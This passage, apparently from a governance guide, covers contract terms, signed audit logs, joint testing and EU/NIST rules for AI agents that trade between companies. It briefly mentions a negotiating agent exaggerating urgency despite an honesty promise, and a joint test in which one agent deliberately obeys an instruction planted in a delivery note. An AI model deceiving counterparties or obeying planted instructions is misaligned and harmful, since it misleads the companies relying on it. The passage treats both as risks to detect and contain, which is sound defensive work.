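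The limit on authority should appear in the agreement as well as in the buyer's own software. In the earlier server purchase, the buyer had no good way out of the deal because the supplier had no reason to suspect that $14,500 was too much. A supplier that had agreed to check a stated limit would have a much weaker claim.

**Notice of changes** is a standard precaution for connected systems. *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges*, a NIST guide by Dempsey, Pillitteri and Regenscheid (2021), advises each organisation to tell its partners about planned changes in writing. It also recommends that a joint board review each change to the link itself beforehand. A partner can't rely on noticing a new model without being told. In the simulation by Nguyen and Husain, the substitute model performed the expected task, so its answers gave no sign that anyone had replaced the original.

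Sometimes the company running the agent doesn't know that the model has changed, because its vendor updates it automatically. The company should use a fixed version if the vendor offers one, and otherwise require the vendor to give notice. Urgent security fixes can't wait five days, so the agreement should let the company install them first and report them the same day.

The incident clause should cover ordinary errors as well as attacks. If a retailer discovers that its agent has been dropping zeros from stock reports, the supplier urgently needs to know, even though no one has broken in. Dempsey and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what an incident report must contain, such as the cause, the affected data and the actual or possible impact.

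Limits on how data is used are hard to enforce once it has left the company. It is safer to keep the agent from seeing data it doesn't need. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which the agent works only with placeholders, such as one for a customer's date of birth. Separate software then fills in the real values that the recipient is allowed to have.

Suppose it costs $700 to return the 930 unwanted units that a supplier shipped because of the false stock report. Under the loss clause, the retailer would pay because its agent made the error. But if the supplier had promised to compare each report with sales and had switched off that check, the supplier would pay. The agreement should also name an arbitrator and define what counts as evidence. Otherwise, each company can insist that its agent acted correctly while the goods sit in a warehouse.

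None of these terms directly controls what an agent does. A company may promise to bargain honestly, but its agent might still exaggerate how urgently the company needs the goods. Where possible, both companies should build the terms into their software. For example, the retailer's system can refuse to send an order above the limit, and the supplier's can refuse to accept one. Ordinary software can't check a promise like honest bargaining, so for that the companies have to rely on records and penalties.

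### Reconstructing a disputed order

Suppose a supplier delivers 500 cases of soup, but the retailer insists it ordered 50. The retailer's log contains an order for 50, the supplier's order system contains one for 500, and neither company can see where the number changed.

Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the records of its own agents' actions, so that the companies can join them later. To do this, the companies need to put the same identifying number on both copies of a message, synchronise their clocks, and record a hash (a digital fingerprint) of every message they send or receive. The joined log for the soup order might look like this, with invented details and shortened hashes:

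| Time | Signed by | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:01 | Retailer | Agent requests 50 cases |
| 9:00:02 | Retailer | Order 7741 sent, hash `3fa9` |
| 9:00:04 | Supplier | Order 7741 received, hash `3fa9` |
| 9:00:05 | Supplier | Agent enters 500 cases in the order system |
| 9:00:07 | Supplier | Acknowledgment 2086 sent for 500 cases, hash `c41e` |
| 9:00:08 | Retailer | Acknowledgment 2086 received, hash `c41e` |

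The hashes for order 7741 match, so the message did not change in transit. The retailer produces the original, which is for 50 cases and has the same hash. The error therefore arose at the supplier, when its agent entered the order. However, the retailer then received an acknowledgment for 500 cases and took no action. If the retailer had agreed to compare acknowledgments with its orders, it may have to bear some or all of the loss.

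A valid signature proves that someone with the company's key signed the record and that the record hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true. The supplier's software could have logged 50 cases while entering 500, and the signature would still be valid. The signature also doesn't prove that anyone authorised the order, or that the company itself signed. Nguyen and Husain note that an agent's actions are undeniable only as long as nobody has stolen the signing key.

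A company could also leave out an embarrassing record. If the retailer deleted the last line of the log, it could claim that the acknowledgment never arrived. To prevent this, the retailer's software can return a signed receipt containing the message's hash, and the supplier can keep the receipt. The ordinary EDI receipt could do this if it included the hash and a signature.

Signatures don't prevent a company from rewriting its own log after a dispute begins, because it can sign the new version with the same key. To make such changes detectable, the companies can send each other the hash of their latest log entry every evening. If hashes chain the log's entries together, as in the earlier student-records example, any later change to those entries would conflict with the hash the partner already holds. A company could still falsify that day's entries before the evening exchange, so a busy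 link may need an exchange every hour.

The companies don't have to show each other everything. In the scheme by Nguyen and Husain, the log stores a hash of each action's details instead of the details. A hash can't reveal the quantity in an order, though, so both companies must also keep the original messages for as long as they keep the log.

There is little evidence on how well joined logs work between real companies. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, all the organisations wrote to one shared log, so the simulation didn't test joining separate logs. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found that few documented deployments reliably allow all three. A company and its partner could start with one type of document, such as purchase orders,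 and check whether they can reconstruct ten old orders together.

### Testing two agents together

Two agents can each pass their own company's tests and still fail together. Suppose a retailer needs 100 cases a day, but its supplier has only 80 to spare. The retailer's agent orders 100 and receives 80% of them. The next day it orders 125, because 80% of 125 is 100. The supplier still has only 80 cases, so it now delivers 64% of the order, and the agent raises its next order again:

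| Day | Cases ordered | Cases delivered | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 2 | 125 | 80 | 64% |
| 3 | 156 | 80 | 51% |
| 4 | 195 | 80 | 41% |

After four days, the orders have nearly doubled although shoppers want exactly what they wanted before. If the supplier's agent treats orders as demand, it may tell the factory to double production. The retailer would miss this in a test where the simulated supplier always delivers in full. The supplier would miss it if its simulated customers order the same amount every day. (The example is invented.)

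Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that partners test their agents together in a shared environment that resembles the real link. The two companies can connect their test systems and run cases such as:

- a stock report with a missing zero
- an order with an ambiguous deadline
- a week in which the supplier can deliver only half of each order
- a planted instruction in a delivery note
- a two-hour outage, followed by a queue of held orders

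The two companies should test the planted instruction by deliberately letting one agent obey it and checking whether the other agent spreads the damage. They can't learn this by testing either agent alone.

Dempsey and colleagues give similar advice for connected systems in general. They recommend simulating traffic at the expected volume and checking that the receiving system interprets it correctly, preferably on equipment separate from live operations. Partners should agree beforehand on what counts as a pass, retest after each correction, and monitor the connection closely once it goes live.

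A few runs can easily miss a rare failure, as in the simulated supply chains. If the failure occurs in one run in 100, the companies need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that current evaluation methods rely on simplified simulations that differ widely from actual deployments.

**If the partner refuses,** the company can build simulated partners and test its own agent against them. Simulated partners that are copies of its own agent are likely to share its assumptions. If the company's agent reads "deadline" as an arrival date, a copy will probably do the same, and the test won't reveal that the real supplier means the shipping date. The company should use several models and give some of them different definitions, bad data or unhelpful goals. Replaying the partner's past messages makes the test more realistic, but it can't show how the partner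 would react to something new.

Testing with a simulated partner is weaker than testing with the real one, so the company should also open the link more cautiously. It could accept only fixed fields, set low caps, and have a person review every order for the first month. If the partner also refuses to say whether it uses an agent, the company can assume it does.

### Existing duties for connected companies

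Companies may already have duties to manage the security of their connections. The NIST guide, the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, cover different groups of companies:

| | NIST guide | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it applies to | US federal agencies, as guidance. Others may use it voluntarily | Mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, food wholesale and vehicle manufacturing | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms |
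| What it covers | Any exchange of information between organisations | Security, including relationships with direct suppliers and service providers | Contracts with providers of digital services |
| Contract terms | Recommends written agreements on security, incidents and changes | Prescribes no standard contract | Lists required terms |
| Joint tests | Recommends testing the connection | Requires companies to assess their security measures, but not to test jointly with suppliers | Some providers must take part in a financial firm's security tests |
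| Rules specific to AI agents | None | None | None |

The guide by Dempsey and colleagues dates from July 2021, and NIST lists no later revision. Much of it applies to agents unchanged. For example, it tells partners to check whether their databases use compatible names for the same data, which would help with a field like "deadline". Other parts assume human users. Under the guide, people who access exchanged information may have to take training and sign a statement that they understand their responsibilities. An agent can't take responsibility by signing a form, so the person who runs it should sign instead.

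NIS2 applies through national laws. Its Article 21 requires companies to consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities and the quality of its cybersecurity practices. An agent with access to a customer's systems falls within that general duty, although the directive doesn't mention such agents. Under Article 23, a company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. It must tell the recipients of its services only where appropriate, so a trading partner can't count on hearing about every incident. It is also unclear whether a wrong order counts as an incident if nobody attacked the agent that sent it.

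DORA has applied since January 2025 and has the most detailed contract rules. Under Article 30, contracts with digital service providers must cover matters such as service levels, data locations, help during an incident and termination. If the service supports a critical or important function, the provider must also report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver. This reporting duty might cover a major model change, but it could easily exclude a small edit to an agent's instructions.

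DORA also doesn't cover every business partner of a financial firm. If an insurer rents an AI agent to process claims, the vendor probably counts as a digital service provider. A garage that uses its own agent to send the insurer repair bills probably doesn't, because it sells repairs. The insurer would need its own agreement with the garage to require disclosure or joint tests.

**Changes under discussion.** In January 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*, companies could use a certificate to help show that they comply, and the Commission would publish guidelines on which security requirements companies may pass on to suppliers. The summary mentions no rules for AI agents. National governments were still examining the package later in 2026, according to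 the Council of the EU's progress report, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

An earlier proposal, from November 2025, would create a single framework for reporting cyber incidents and clarify how NIS2 fits with DORA, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance*. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on simpler reporting rules. This position is not yet law, because the Council still has to reach an agreement with the Parliament. Companies should therefore write their agreements for the current rules and plan to review the reporting clause.

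### Small suppliers and large buyers

NIS2 exempts most small companies, but it still affects them through their customers. Suppliers of regulated companies often have to answer questionnaires and requests for information, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity*. In *EU to revamp cyber legislation*, the law firm Linklaters expects that standard questionnaires would be a relief to suppliers with many regulated customers.

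Contract terms about AI agents could add a lot of work. Suppose a supplier has 30 customers, and each sends its own questionnaire every year. If each questionnaire takes four hours, the supplier spends 120 hours a year on them. If it also updates its agent six times a year, it has to send 180 notices, and a half-day joint test with each customer after each update would take 90 working days. A company with eight employees can't do this, and it might hide its agent to avoid the work.

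The proposed EU guidelines could reduce the number of different questionnaires. The Commission expects its NIS2 changes to ease the compliance burden for 28,700 companies, including 6,200 micro and small ones, according to TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers*. That forecast covers all the changes, so it doesn't show how much time suppliers would save on questionnaires.

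Trading partners can also reduce the work by matching the terms of each link to the damage it could do. If a supplier's agent can only confirm orders worth up to $500 a day, disclosure, a cap and a phone number are probably enough. A joint test makes more sense for a supplier that restocks a hundred shops automatically. An industry group could publish one set of test cases, so that the supplier runs them once per update and sends all 30 customers the same results. Shared tests would miss problems specific to one customer's agent, so customers with risky links should still do their own joint tests.

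A more serious objection is that large buyers will dictate the terms. Many already do. Amazon, for example, imposed its agent rules on all sellers. A buyer could make its suppliers liable for every error, change its own agent without notice, or demand to read the instructions given to a supplier's negotiation agent, which might include the supplier's lowest acceptable price.

The best protection against this is to make the terms mutual, so a buyer that wants five days' notice of changes must give the same notice. A buyer has a legitimate need to know when the supplier's instructions change, and the supplier can meet it by sending a hash of them, which changes whenever the instructions do but doesn't reveal the text. Dempsey and colleagues recommend that partners decide at the start how to divide the costs of a connection, and it would be reasonable for a buyer that requires extra tests to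 pay for them.

A small supplier may not have enough bargaining power to get any of this. It can still cap its shipments and have a person review unusually large orders, neither of which requires the buyer's consent. But if the buyer charges for late deliveries, the supplier may have to pay when a review delays an order.
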